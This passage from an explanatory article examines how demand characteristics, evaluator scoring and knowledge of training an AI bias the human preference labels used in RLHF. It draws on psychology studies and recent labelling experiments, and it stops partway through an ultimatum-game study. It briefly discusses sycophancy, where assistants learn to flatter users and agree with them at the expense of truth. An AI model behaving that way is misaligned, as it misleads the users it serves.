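# Evaluator awareness and demand effects in the human preference labels used to train AI assistants

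## Preference labels and demand effects

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better, and training then makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of answers people chose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person who compares or rates the answers is an evaluator, though companies also use the terms annotator, rater and labeler. The recorded choice is a preference label.

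Evaluators know that somebody wants their judgement. They often know as well that their answers train an AI, and many of them receive scores for their own work. Evaluator awareness is this knowledge, and it can change which answer a person picks. Psychologists ran into the same difficulty in the middle of the twentieth century, when they noticed that participants guessed what a study was for and behaved accordingly. The cues that allow such guesses are demand characteristics, and the change in answers that the cues cause is a demand effect. The classic evidence comes from psychology experiments, usually with students, and not from preference labelling. (An AI model's own recognition that it is facing a test is a different matter, which concerns how the model behaves and not how people label.)

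### From the evaluator's screen to the trained assistant

For example, a user might ask an assistant whether her cover letter is ready to send. In answer A, the assistant praises the letter and suggests one small wording change. In answer B, it points out that the letter never mentions the main requirement in the job advertisement and shows where to add it.

An evaluator sees both answers and marks a preference on a scale. Some early projects used eight steps, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and an even number of steps rules out a tie. Before training, the developer reduces the eight steps to a binary label that records only which answer the evaluator preferred. A cue that shifts a faint preference for A to a faint preference for B therefore reverses the label, but one that only strengthens a preference for B doesn't change it. The label is also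 purely relative, since the evaluator picks the better answer even when both are poor.

Professional workforces produce most of these labels. The developer and a data company first agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents with corner cases and priorities. The labels then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early data than the later data. Other labels come from ordinary users, who choose which of two answers they prefer while using a product. Many products also collect ratings after an interaction, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Outsiders can rarely inspect any of this. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

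The labels go into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. No evaluator supplies these numbers. The reward model learns them from the choices, with the help of an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that an evaluator chooses one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, then

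$$P(B \text{ chosen over } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the reward model currently scores the flattering answer A at 0.5 and the critical answer B at 1.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 evaluators will choose B. Scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

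Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring B and 1.31 for a label favoring A, so the unexpected label changes the scores more. Over many labels, these changes balance out when the predicted share matches the observed one. If 73 in 100 evaluators choose B, the difference between the scores settles near 1, and if they split evenly, it settles at 0. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so an evaluator who picked B on its merits and one who picked it to please the developer change the scores by the same amount.

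In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model takes the evaluators' place and scores far more answers than people could read, so any pattern it learned from their labels shapes answers that no evaluator saw.

### Demand characteristics

The idea that participants work out what a study is for is an old one, and the standard account is Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne studied hypnosis and wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter. To test this, he needed a task so pointless that people would refuse it or soon stop without hypnosis. His group gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions per sheet, took away their watches and told them to keep working.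 After five and a half hours the participants were still working, and the experimenter gave up. In a harsher version, the experimenter used a card to instruct participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They still continued for several hours, and when the researchers asked them about it afterwards, they called it an endurance test or something similar.

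Participants had supplied a purpose where there was none. Orne concluded that participants treat an experiment almost as a problem to solve, trying to find out what the researcher wants to show and then responding in a way that supports it. He defined demand characteristics as all the cues that convey the hypothesis, including rumours about the study, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter and the laboratory. Researchers tend to overlook that the procedure is also a cue. Anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, can tell that the researcher expects a change. An evaluator who compares a long run of pairs in which one answer flatters the user and the other corrects them can guess the hypothesis in much the same way.

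The additions study was an informal pilot with three or four people in a group, and it is better evidence of obedience than of guessing. Two further studies provide more direct evidence of guessing. *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997) describes one in which Orne demonstrated hypnosis to two sections of a psychology course. He taught one section the false idea that hypnotised people develop a rigid dominant hand. An experimenter then hypnotised volunteers from both sections without knowing which demonstration they had seen. Five of the nine volunteers from the misinformed section showed the invented symptom, compared with none of the nine from the other.

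The other study dealt with sensory deprivation, a then fashionable practice of isolating people from sound and light to study the effects, but Orne left out the deprivation. All participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button, while ten others had no button and learned that they were a control group. The groups differed in the direction the cues suggested on 13 of 14 measures, and 6 of these differences were significant at the 10 per cent level. The threshold was lenient and the sample small, so the study is valuable mainly for its design, which changed only the cues and kept the task the same.

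Orne concluded from long interviews that people respond to demand characteristics largely without conscious intent. Corneille and Lush go further in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, arguing that a demand effect can be a real change in what a person experiences. If they are right, an evaluator who leans towards the answer the developer seems to want may sincerely find that answer better. Participants also do not always disclose their guesses about a study's hypothesis. Corneille and Lush cite a study by Nichols and Maner in which the researchers told participants the hypothesis at the outset, yet none admitted to knowing it when interviewed later.

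Stronger cues may not always produce larger effects. Orne suspected that the most potent cues convey a study's purpose effectively but not obviously. When the researcher's wish is too obvious, he wrote, participants may try so hard to be honest that they become biased in the opposite direction. Although he offered this as a suspicion rather than a finding, it is a reason not to assume we know which way a cue will bias participants.

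### Helping, resisting and looking good

In Rosnow and Rosenthal's model, a cue affects a participant's behavior only if the participant notices it, wants to act on it and is able to. When labeling preferences, for example, an evaluator who believes that the developer dislikes flattery can act on that belief only if one answer flatters more than the other. Motivation is harder to identify than ability, and it matters more, because evaluators with different motives can respond to the same cue with opposite choices.

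Orne himself proposed that demand effects come from participants' wish to help. His participants believed in science and wanted the study to succeed, and would ask afterward whether they had ruined the experiment. He called this the role of the "good subject". An evaluator who hopes to contribute to better AI would have a similar motive.

Some participants instead work against the study. The article *Demand Characteristics in UX Research* traces this idea to Masling, who in 1966 described what is now known as the "screw-you effect". Corneille and Lush also allow for participants who react against the hypothesis once they recognise it. An evaluator with a grudge against the client, or against AI in general, could choose the worse answer on purpose.

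A third motive, which has little to do with the study's success, is what Rosenberg (1965) called evaluation apprehension. In *When dissonance fails*, he proposed that participants expect the experimenter to judge them and look for the response that will earn approval or at least avoid disapproval. He re-examined a well-known finding from research on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) that people changed their opinion more when they received a smaller reward for arguing against it. Rosenberg attributed this to worry about the experimenter's judgment. His results matched his prediction, though he called for more direct tests of the mechanism.

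Later work provides more evidence for the behavioural effects of evaluation apprehension than for its anxiety component. In *Assessment of the existence of the anxiety component in evaluation apprehension*, participants in the high-apprehension condition rated photographs more positively than those in the low-apprehension condition, but the two groups' scores on an anxiety scale did not differ. The experiment has some relevance to labelling because the difference appeared in participants' ratings.

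Demand effects are closely related to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good by common standards, whoever is asking. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Evaluation apprehension, social desirability, and the interpretation of test correlations* covers 63 Harvard and Radcliffe students who completed questionnaires on social desirability and anxiety. Students with high social desirability scores tended to report less anxiety, but the link was much weaker where the researchers had kept evaluation apprehension low. People who habitually describe themselves favourably apparently do so most when they feel that someone is assessing them.

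Rosnow and Rosenthal describe a dispute over whether participants would rather help the researcher or look good when they can't do both. Sigall, Aronson and Van Hoose designed a study in which complying with the apparent hypothesis would reflect badly on participants, and found that participants protected their image. Adair and Schachter modified the experiment and found that the wish to comply was stronger. Another team challenged that result and again found that people preferred to look good. In *Positive Self-Presentation*, Christensen reviewed the literature on participant roles and judged that none of them, including the good subject and the apprehensive subject, had conclusive support. He argued for a single underlying motive, the wish to present oneself well.

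When Rosnow and Aiken had 88 students compare being a research participant with everyday situations, the students saw it as most like giving anonymously to charity and helping in a laboratory without pay, and less like a final exam or a job interview. This probably does not carry over to evaluators, who are often doing a job for a client who may stop sending them work. For them, the job interview is probably the better comparison and looking good the more likely motive, though none of these studies tested that.

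### The Hawthorne effect

People may also behave differently because someone is studying them, whether or not they have guessed the purpose. This claim is called the Hawthorne effect, after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 and recorded how many telephone parts the workers finished. In the famous textbook version, output rose with every change, even when the lights were dimmed, because the workers responded to the attention.

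The original data do not support this. Scholars thought them lost until Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Every lighting change took effect on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays without a change, because it was always very low on Saturdays. In one analysis, output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during experiments than before them, but the difference disappeared once Levitt and List allowed for each room's own pattern by month and year. They found only weak hints of an effect, such as a slightly stronger response to artificial light, which the workers knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight. Rosnow and Rosenthal report H. McIlvaine Parsons's finding that workers in the plant's later experiments received figures on their output and earned more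 when it rose, which would explain higher productivity without any effect of attention.

The Hawthorne factory studies are poor evidence for the effect named after them, though they are not evidence against it. An experiment by Irwin Silverman, described by Rosnow and Rosenthal, is closer to an evaluator's situation because it measured changes in opinion rather than in the rate of work. Students read a short argument for teaching large classes by closed-circuit television. They were more easily persuaded if they knew they were subjects in an experiment, and also if they had to sign their opinions rather than give them anonymously. Observation that only makes evaluators work harder gives the developer better labels, because they read more carefully, but it becomes a problem when it changes which answer they choose.

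### What counts as distortion

A label is distorted when it departs from the target judgement, which is the judgement the developer wants from the evaluator. Distortion therefore has no meaning until the developer has settled on a target. On some projects the target is the evaluator's own view of which answer is better, and on others it is the correct application of a written guideline.

Suppose the guideline in the cover letter example ranks an answer that identifies a serious fault above one that doesn't mention it. The evaluator finds the praise in answer A more pleasant and would have picked A without the guideline, but she follows the guideline and picks B. The guideline changed her choice as the developer intended, so her label is not distorted.

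Suppose instead that the project has no such rule and the developer wants the rater's own view. She still likes A better, but the last twenty pairs all compared praise with criticism and the recruitment notice mentioned honest AI, so she concludes that the developer hopes criticism will win and marks B. This label is distorted, but the stored record is identical to the one from the first case. If she had concluded that the developer was building a friendly product, the same motive would have led her to mark A.

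Interpreting a guideline is not always easy to distinguish from guessing what the developer wants. Corneille and Lush point out that people routinely look past the literal words of a request to what the speaker wants; someone who hears "Can you hand me the pepper?" passes the pepper. Evaluators have to interpret guidelines too, because guidelines never cover every case. A workable test is whether the developer, on hearing the evaluator's reasoning, would accept it as a reading of the guideline. The developer would accept "The missing requirement is a serious fault", but would reject "You seem to want a blunt assistant" if the project had asked for the evaluator's own opinion. If the developer cannot say whether the reasoning is acceptable, the problem is with the project rather than the evaluator.

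Labels can also be wrong, or seem wrong, for several reasons other than demand effects. An inattentive evaluator who clicks on the first answer without reading the second may well miss the target judgement, but not because of any belief about what the developer wants. Another evaluator reads both answers carefully and has no preference, but has to invent one if the scale doesn't allow ties. If she picks at random, she isn't responding to a demand, though a cue can easily decide her choice when she has no other basis for it.

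People most often confuse demand effects with an evaluator's sincere liking for flattery. Suppose an evaluator prefers response A because he enjoys reading praise. If the target judgement is his own view, his label is accurate, and an assistant that learns to flatter from many such labels has learned something true about its evaluators. Lambert makes the related observation that sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of truth, often reflects human traits that developers don't think to address in the criteria they give evaluators. Hiding the project's purpose would not change such labels. The developer would have to change the target judgement, for instance with a rule that puts accuracy above warmth.

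In principle, one comparison can separate these cases. The same evaluator judges the same two answers, and only what she can infer about the developer's wishes changes. A demand effect is the difference this makes to her choice. The careless evaluator and the one who sincerely likes praise would choose as before. Randomised experiments measure the size of the effect in the same way, but they compare groups instead of testing a single person.

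Careless clicks fall on both answers, at least when the software shuffles their order, so the real preference still shows with enough labels, though in weaker form. But evaluators on the same project tend to see the same cues. Orne expected most participants to interpret a clear-cut cue the same way, and when evaluators also share a motive, their choices shift in the same direction. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not average out this shared distortion and makes the wrong score difference look more certain.

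## Writing instructions and scoring evaluators

Many of the cues that evaluators share come from the job, including its recruitment notice and scoring system. Three experiments from 2025 give direct evidence on how such cues change labels because they collected real preferences, but two used driving scenes and only one used an assistant's answers. There is less evidence on scoring, and it comes mostly from theory and fieldwork.

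### What each part of the job gives away

Evaluators encounter the first cue about which answers are wanted before they are hired. A notice for a "safety project" that seeks people with medical training suggests that cautious answers will do well. Researchers sometimes include such cues on purpose. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car, so that they would think more about how a learning car might behave and less about the clips themselves. This also told participants that their answers would train an AI, which may itself change how they label.

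Most of what an evaluator infers from a guideline is what the developer intends. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI asked evaluators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same pair of answers could properly receive opposite labels under the two instructions. But an evaluator may also draw unintended conclusions from how much space a guideline gives each topic. If four pages deal with flattery and half a page with everything else, the evaluator may conclude that the developer has a problem with flattery and mark down warm answers that break no rule.

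When the guideline is vague, evaluators look for hints elsewhere, above all in the worked examples. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept their instructions generic and never defined the "quality" that evaluators had to judge. But their one-hour training session used examples about helpfulness, harmlessness and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so the evaluators learned what to look for. Evaluators can also pick up patterns that the author of the examples never noticed. If the better answer is the shorter one in five examples out of six, some evaluators will start to prefer short answers.

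A qualification test gives evaluators a cue about what the developer wants if they find out which answers pass. It also filters out candidates whose taste differs from the test author's. The people who remain agree with the developer more often, even if none of them guessed what the developer wanted or changed an answer, and in the finished data this looks the same as a demand effect.

How much a reference question reveals about the researchers' preferences depends on its content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included pairs in which one answer responded to a different prompt. Evaluators rated that answer lower more than 97 per cent of the time, and they could have learned almost nothing from it about what the researchers preferred. Dandekar and colleagues used one pair in which a car crashed into a guardrail and another in which a car ran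 a red light. Since their study measured whether people prefer safer driving to faster driving, these checks may have suggested to evaluators that safety mattered. All three groups had to pass the checks, so the checks wouldn't explain a difference between groups, but they could have made everyone more cautious.

Agreement scores are less specific, but evaluators receive them repeatedly. An evaluator who sees her score after each batch can experiment, and if it rises in a week when she chose more critical answers, she'll probably keep choosing them. When the score compares her with other evaluators, she scores well by predicting their choices, which is a different task from judging the answers. Feedback from a reviewer is more specific because it concerns a particular label. A comment such as "A is too soft" may be a fair correction under the guideline, but the evaluator can easily apply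 it to pairs on which the project wanted her own view. It may also reflect the reviewer's taste rather than the developer's.

Evaluators can lose pay or be removed if they guess wrong about which answer the developer wants, although these penalties reveal little about what that answer is. On crowdwork platforms, later clients can also see a worker's record. Hosking and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with a 100 per cent approval rating from earlier tasks. A worker who wants to keep a perfect rating has good reason to avoid answers that a client might reject.

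### An experiment in steering preferences

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) set out to produce such influence, which most researchers treat as a nuisance. A learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into choices, and if people use another rule, the algorithm learns the wrong values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the assumed rule, rather than taking the usual approach of finding a rule that describes people better.

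Their participants judged clips from a simple driving game in which a van moves across a grid. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock takes 1 away. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Participants first learned these values by playing. They then saw pairs of short clips, mostly three moves long, and chose the better clip in each pair. Because everybody had learned the same point values, the researchers could calculate which clip was better under each rule.

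Under the first rule, called partial return, a clip is as good as the points collected in it. Under the second, called regret, what counts is how far the driving in the clip fell short of the best possible. In a game without chance,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{points in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the highest number of points that a perfect driver could still earn from that square. Suppose that in clip A the van picks up one coin and ends five moves from the destination, while in clip B it finds no coin but ends three moves away. Clip A has cost 2 points and clip B has cost 3, so the points rule favours A. With ordinary road ahead, however, the whole journey costs 7 points after A and only 6 after B, so the regret rule favours B. The algorithm then puts the chosen quantity into the same logistic formula that reward models use for text.

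The three interventions differed in how openly they pushed participants. In the first, the screen showed either the points or the regret for each clip beside it, but nobody told participants to use the figures. The second trained participants to calculate one of these quantities. They practised on three clips with feedback and then labelled several sets of practice pairs. Between sets, the researchers told them the rule, took them through an example, corrected their choices and warned them against the rival rule. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

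The table gives the share of choices that matched the rule the researchers were aiming for.

| What changed | Rule aimed for | Control group | Influenced group | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Points | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Points | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
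| Training, then a different game | Points | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question only | Points | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Question only, game with chance | Expected outcome | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Question only, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

The figures on the screen come closest to a demand cue, since they implied a standard without prescribing one. The control group had also seen both quantities while learning to play, so the groups differed only in what the labelling screen displayed. But the figures also saved people the arithmetic, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of hinting at what mattered.

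Training made participants much more likely to follow the points rule, which people seldom follow on their own. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they had agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule but only 4.2 for the points rule. Three quarters of the points group's labels therefore followed a rule that its members agreed with only about half the time. If the labels were meant to capture evaluators' own views, many of them would be distorted.

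The labels of people trained on the points rule fitted the regret rule worse than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue from this that training did not simply help people to understand the game, because better understanding should have brought the labels closer to both rules.

Training carried over only partly when participants went on to judge clips from another game, which had a spaceship and different point values. Participants who had learned the points rule still followed it, but those who had learned the regret rule did no better than the control group. The regret group also found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the quantity their rule used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, but the control group already followed the regret rule in 73 per cent of its choices, which left less room for improvement.

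Changing the question was the easiest intervention and the least reliable. It moved labels significantly towards the points rule but had no significant effect in the direction of regret. The follow-up added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a poor decision can end well. This separates regret, which is based on the decision, from the expected outcome, which also counts where the van ends up. Neither wording had a significant effect in the intended direction. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to direct attention to the expected outcome, instead brought the labels significantly closer to the regret rule. The researchers had drafted candidates for their main questions and chosen the wording by a ranked vote among themselves, so a developer who rewrites a question in an afternoon shouldn't expect to know which way it will shift the labels.

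The samples were small. The first experiment had 39 to 43 participants per group, but the others had only 9 or 10. Each of the small groups produced about 500 labels, and the significance tests use labels rather than people as the unit, so one or two unusual participants could affect the results more than the p-values suggest. Exclusions may also have made the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. The researchers dropped people who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred a clip that ended with a sheep to one that didn't. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the points group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the question experiment, it removed 33 of 60.

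Labels that fit the assumed rule usually also taught the algorithm better values. The researchers trained the algorithm on subsets of the labels and counted how often it learned to drive near-perfectly. Showing labelers figures helped. Changing the question also helped in the game without chance, even where it had barely changed the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that training labelers always improved what the algorithm learned, but their own summary marks training them on the points rule in the original game as worse than the control. They attribute this to a shortage of clips in which the van reaches the destination. The results improved when they added 50 artificial pairs of that kind.

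These rules do not transfer directly to an assistant's answers. Most preference labels for text concern a single reply, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules differ little in that case. Their experiment shows that what the screen displays, how people are trained and how the question is worded can each change the labels of people who have learned the same values. It remains unknown how much rewording the question would change labels for a cover letter.

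### Beliefs about what the AI can do

An evaluator may also judge an action by what she thinks the AI can do. A short route along a cliff is best for a perfect driver but a bad idea for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect labels by randomly dividing participants into three groups. One first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no video. The two groups that saw a video also said which skills the car still needed to learn. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal.

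People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If every person in one group is compared with every person in the other, leaving ties aside, the person who had seen the crashes made the safer choices in about 66 of 100 comparisons. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covers 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and only answers given with extreme confidence, so we can't tell from it what happens when evaluators are unsure, which is when a cue may well matter most.

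The most obvious explanation is that the crashes lowered people's opinion of the car, and their written comments were more critical. But showing a crash and then asking what the car should learn also hints fairly strongly that safety is the issue. Some participants may have chosen the cautious drive because it seemed to be the answer the researchers wanted. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the crashes but was told that a different car had caused them.

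Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge with the trained AI's real abilities in mind, and they do not regard the influence of beliefs as a fault. In a simplified setting, they prove that if an evaluator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before.

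They also ran a simulation with artificial evaluators and an agent that sometimes moved at random. When the agent did so half the time, labels from evaluators who assumed it was perfect led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 when evaluators knew the true error rate. But at an error rate of 10 per cent, assuming a perfect agent gave the better result (3.11 against 1.47). Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell evaluators about the system's known limitations. In a labelling project, this gives evaluators another passage in the guideline from which they can infer a preferred answer. For example, a note that the assistant often gets medical doses wrong may lead them to favour evasive answers about medicine even when the dose on the screen is correct.

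### Rating one answer or choosing between two

The task format can also alter labels. According to Lambert, developers usually train on comparisons, but some projects collect a score for each answer and then build pairs from the scores, for instance by matching the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. This works only if scores and comparisons record the same judgement.

Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from a public Anthropic dataset. Half the items concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. Thirty-three evaluators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged the same material in two rounds. In one round they rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The rounds took place at different times, in shuffled order, and two people judged every item.

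Neither single ratings nor comparisons were clearly more reliable, contrary to the common belief that comparisons give cleaner data. Agreement between evaluators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts larger disagreements more heavily.

However, the two formats produced different labels. When the researchers turned each person's ratings into a preference and compared it with the same person's direct choice, the two matched in 60 per cent of cases. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12 per cent of cases the evaluator favoured opposite answers. Only about a quarter of the items that evaluators disputed most in one format were also among the most disputed in the other.

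Some of this is bound to be ordinary inconsistency. People change their minds between two sessions even when the format stays the same, and the study didn't repeat a format to measure how often. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. Demand characteristics are one possible reason, though the study didn't test for them. Two answers side by side show the contrast that interests the developer, such as praise against criticism, while an evaluator can infer much less about the developer's interest from a single answer. The students also worked for researchers at their own university. They knew their grades did not depend on how well they agreed with each other, but may still have wanted to do well.

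### When agreement pays

Once a project pays for agreement, an evaluator can have a reason to report an answer she doesn't prefer. Suppose that she prefers A and thinks the reference answer is A with probability $q$. She receives a bonus $b$ if her label matches the reference answer. Reporting something other than her real preference costs her $c$, which stands for the discomfort of misreporting, expressed in money. Her expected payoffs are

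$$\text{report A: } bq \qquad\qquad \text{report B: } b(1-q) - c$$

and she does better by reporting B when

$$b(1 - 2q) > c.$$

With a bonus of 5 cents, $q = 0.3$ and a cost of 1 cent, the left side is 5 × 0.4 = 2 cents, which exceeds the cost, so she reports B. After the cost, she expects 2.5 cents from B and 1.5 cents from A. With the same bonus and cost, she would report A if she gave it at least a 40 per cent chance of being the reference answer. If she gave it 50 per cent or more, no bonus would make her report B.

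The cues from the recruitment notice, the examples and the feedback all act through $q$, so they can affect her label by changing her opinion of the answer key, even if her opinion of the answers stays the same. Shared cues can also give evaluators similar values of $q$. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators prefer A and 40 prefer B, and all of them think there is a 30 per cent chance that A is the reference answer. With the bonus and cost above, the 60 who prefer A switch to B, and the other 40 have no reason to switch. The developer receives 100 labels for B, and the perfect agreement looks like excellent quality.

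When the target judgement is the correct application of a guideline, $q$ is an evaluator's honest estimate of what the guideline requires, and the bonus pays her to set aside her own taste. But the same bonus pays her to hide her own view even when that view is the target.

Real projects usually score only some of the pairs. If 1 pair in 10 is a reference question and she can't tell which, a 5-cent bonus is worth half a cent per pair on average, and in the example she would report A after all. But the threat of removal can easily give her a strong reason to guess the majority's choice, even if she never receives a bonus. Suppose the rest of her contract is worth $400 to her and each mismatch raises her chance of losing it by half a percentage point. A mismatch then costs her $2, or 20 cents per pair on average, so switching gains her 8 cents and costs her 1. Scoring rules that don't reward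 guessing the majority exist, but they are harder to explain to evaluators than a percentage of matches.

### Why developers score evaluators anyway

An evaluator with nothing at stake may not read the answers. If she clicks without reading, she matches the reference answer about half the time. Suppose that careful reading raises this to 90 per cent and takes effort she values at 1.5 cents. With a 5-cent bonus for each match, reading earns her another 2 cents on average, which is more than enough to justify the effort. Without the bonus, only conscience or interest in the task would make her read carefully. The incentive that leads evaluators to guess strategically also leads them to read carefully, so a developer who drops scoring altogether may reduce a distortion shared across evaluators but add a lot of noise to the labels.

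Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in AI answers and another rate the overall quality. Factual errors lowered the overall ratings far less than refusals to answer did. The researchers point out that evaluators look for shortcuts, and a refusal is obvious while a false claim takes time to check. The crowdworkers also missed factual errors that the researchers had caught in their own careful labelling, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. Yet evaluators in this project had passed more than 97 per cent of the attention checks, which tested whether they noticed an answer that belonged to another prompt. Noticing this takes much less effort than checking facts, so a developer who wants the facts checked needs reference questions that test for it.

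Two papers from 2025 treat this as a contract problem, in which a company pays evaluators for care it can only partly observe. Liu, Wang, Ma and Li, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that the company needs both a way of assessing evaluators and a suitable bonus, because neither is very effective alone. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai, Wang and colleagues ask which reference questions the company should use. They derive two requirements, that the answer be highly certain and that the question look like the ordinary work. In an experiment with preference data, such questions revealed more about how evaluators worked than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to tick a certain box.

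High certainty about the reference answers also limits the guessing problem. When anyone who has read both responses can see which is better, an evaluator's own preference matches her guess at the reference answer, so she gains nothing by reporting the guess instead. The risk comes from reference questions on matters of taste, such as how warm an assistant should sound. The reference answer is then one person's preference, and the other evaluators learn to imitate it because they are scored against it.

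### Selection and monitoring in practice

The best-documented case of commercial selection is an old one, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project and chose them partly by how closely they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with the researchers' labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded. A candidate who understood the procedure had good reason to consider what the researchers would choose.

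Ouyang and colleagues also hired evaluators who had not gone through this screening, to check whether the results held for other people. These evaluators agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who had produced the training data. These figures give no sign that screening made the evaluators more uniform, but they don't measure whether the screened evaluators leaned towards the developer's taste.

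Developers have since disclosed much less. Lambert, whose account runs to 2026, describes in detail how developers buy labels, including discounts on the first batches and vendors who delivered only under threat of legal action. But he leaves open who produces the labels and how their workplace affects them. An outsider therefore can't tell how many evaluators a leading developer removes for low agreement, or who decides the reference answers.

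Academic projects are more open about their rules, which are often strict. For their first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 99 per cent and at least 100 completed tasks. They paid a flat fee, meant to come to about $15 an hour, with no bonus for matching a rule, so the shifts they measured didn't depend on paying people to agree. A commercial project that used the same kind of training but also scored evaluators and could remove them might produce larger shifts, though nobody has published that comparison.

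Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for machine learning. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) reports that the priorities of clients and managers shaped how workers interpreted the images, and that workers tried to anticipate what the client would want. Most people involved treated this as a normal part of good service. Earlier research had mostly attributed biased labels to the workers' own prejudices. The study concerns images rather than preferences and doesn't measure the size of the effect. But it suggests that a developer who wants evaluators' own opinions will have to say so explicitly and avoid scoring them against someone else's, because people in this line of work have learned that the client's opinion is what counts.

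## Telling evaluators that their answers train an AI

Even evaluators who have never seen a guideline or a score usually know that their labels will train an AI. This gives them a reason to choose the answer they want the assistant to learn, even if they would rather have received the other one. The best evidence that such knowledge changes behaviour comes from three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who studied a bargaining game played for a few cents, not preference labels.

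### A bargaining game with an AI that learns

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive what the proposer suggested, and if she rejects the offer, neither receives anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But responders often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total, and a prominent explanation is that an unfair offer makes them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

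Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people online, all as responders, and excluded four who had reloaded the page and so seen both versions of the study. Each participant played 24 rounds over $10, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. The offers ran from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI and that they would meet this AI in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. They told the other 103, the control group, only about the follow-up session.

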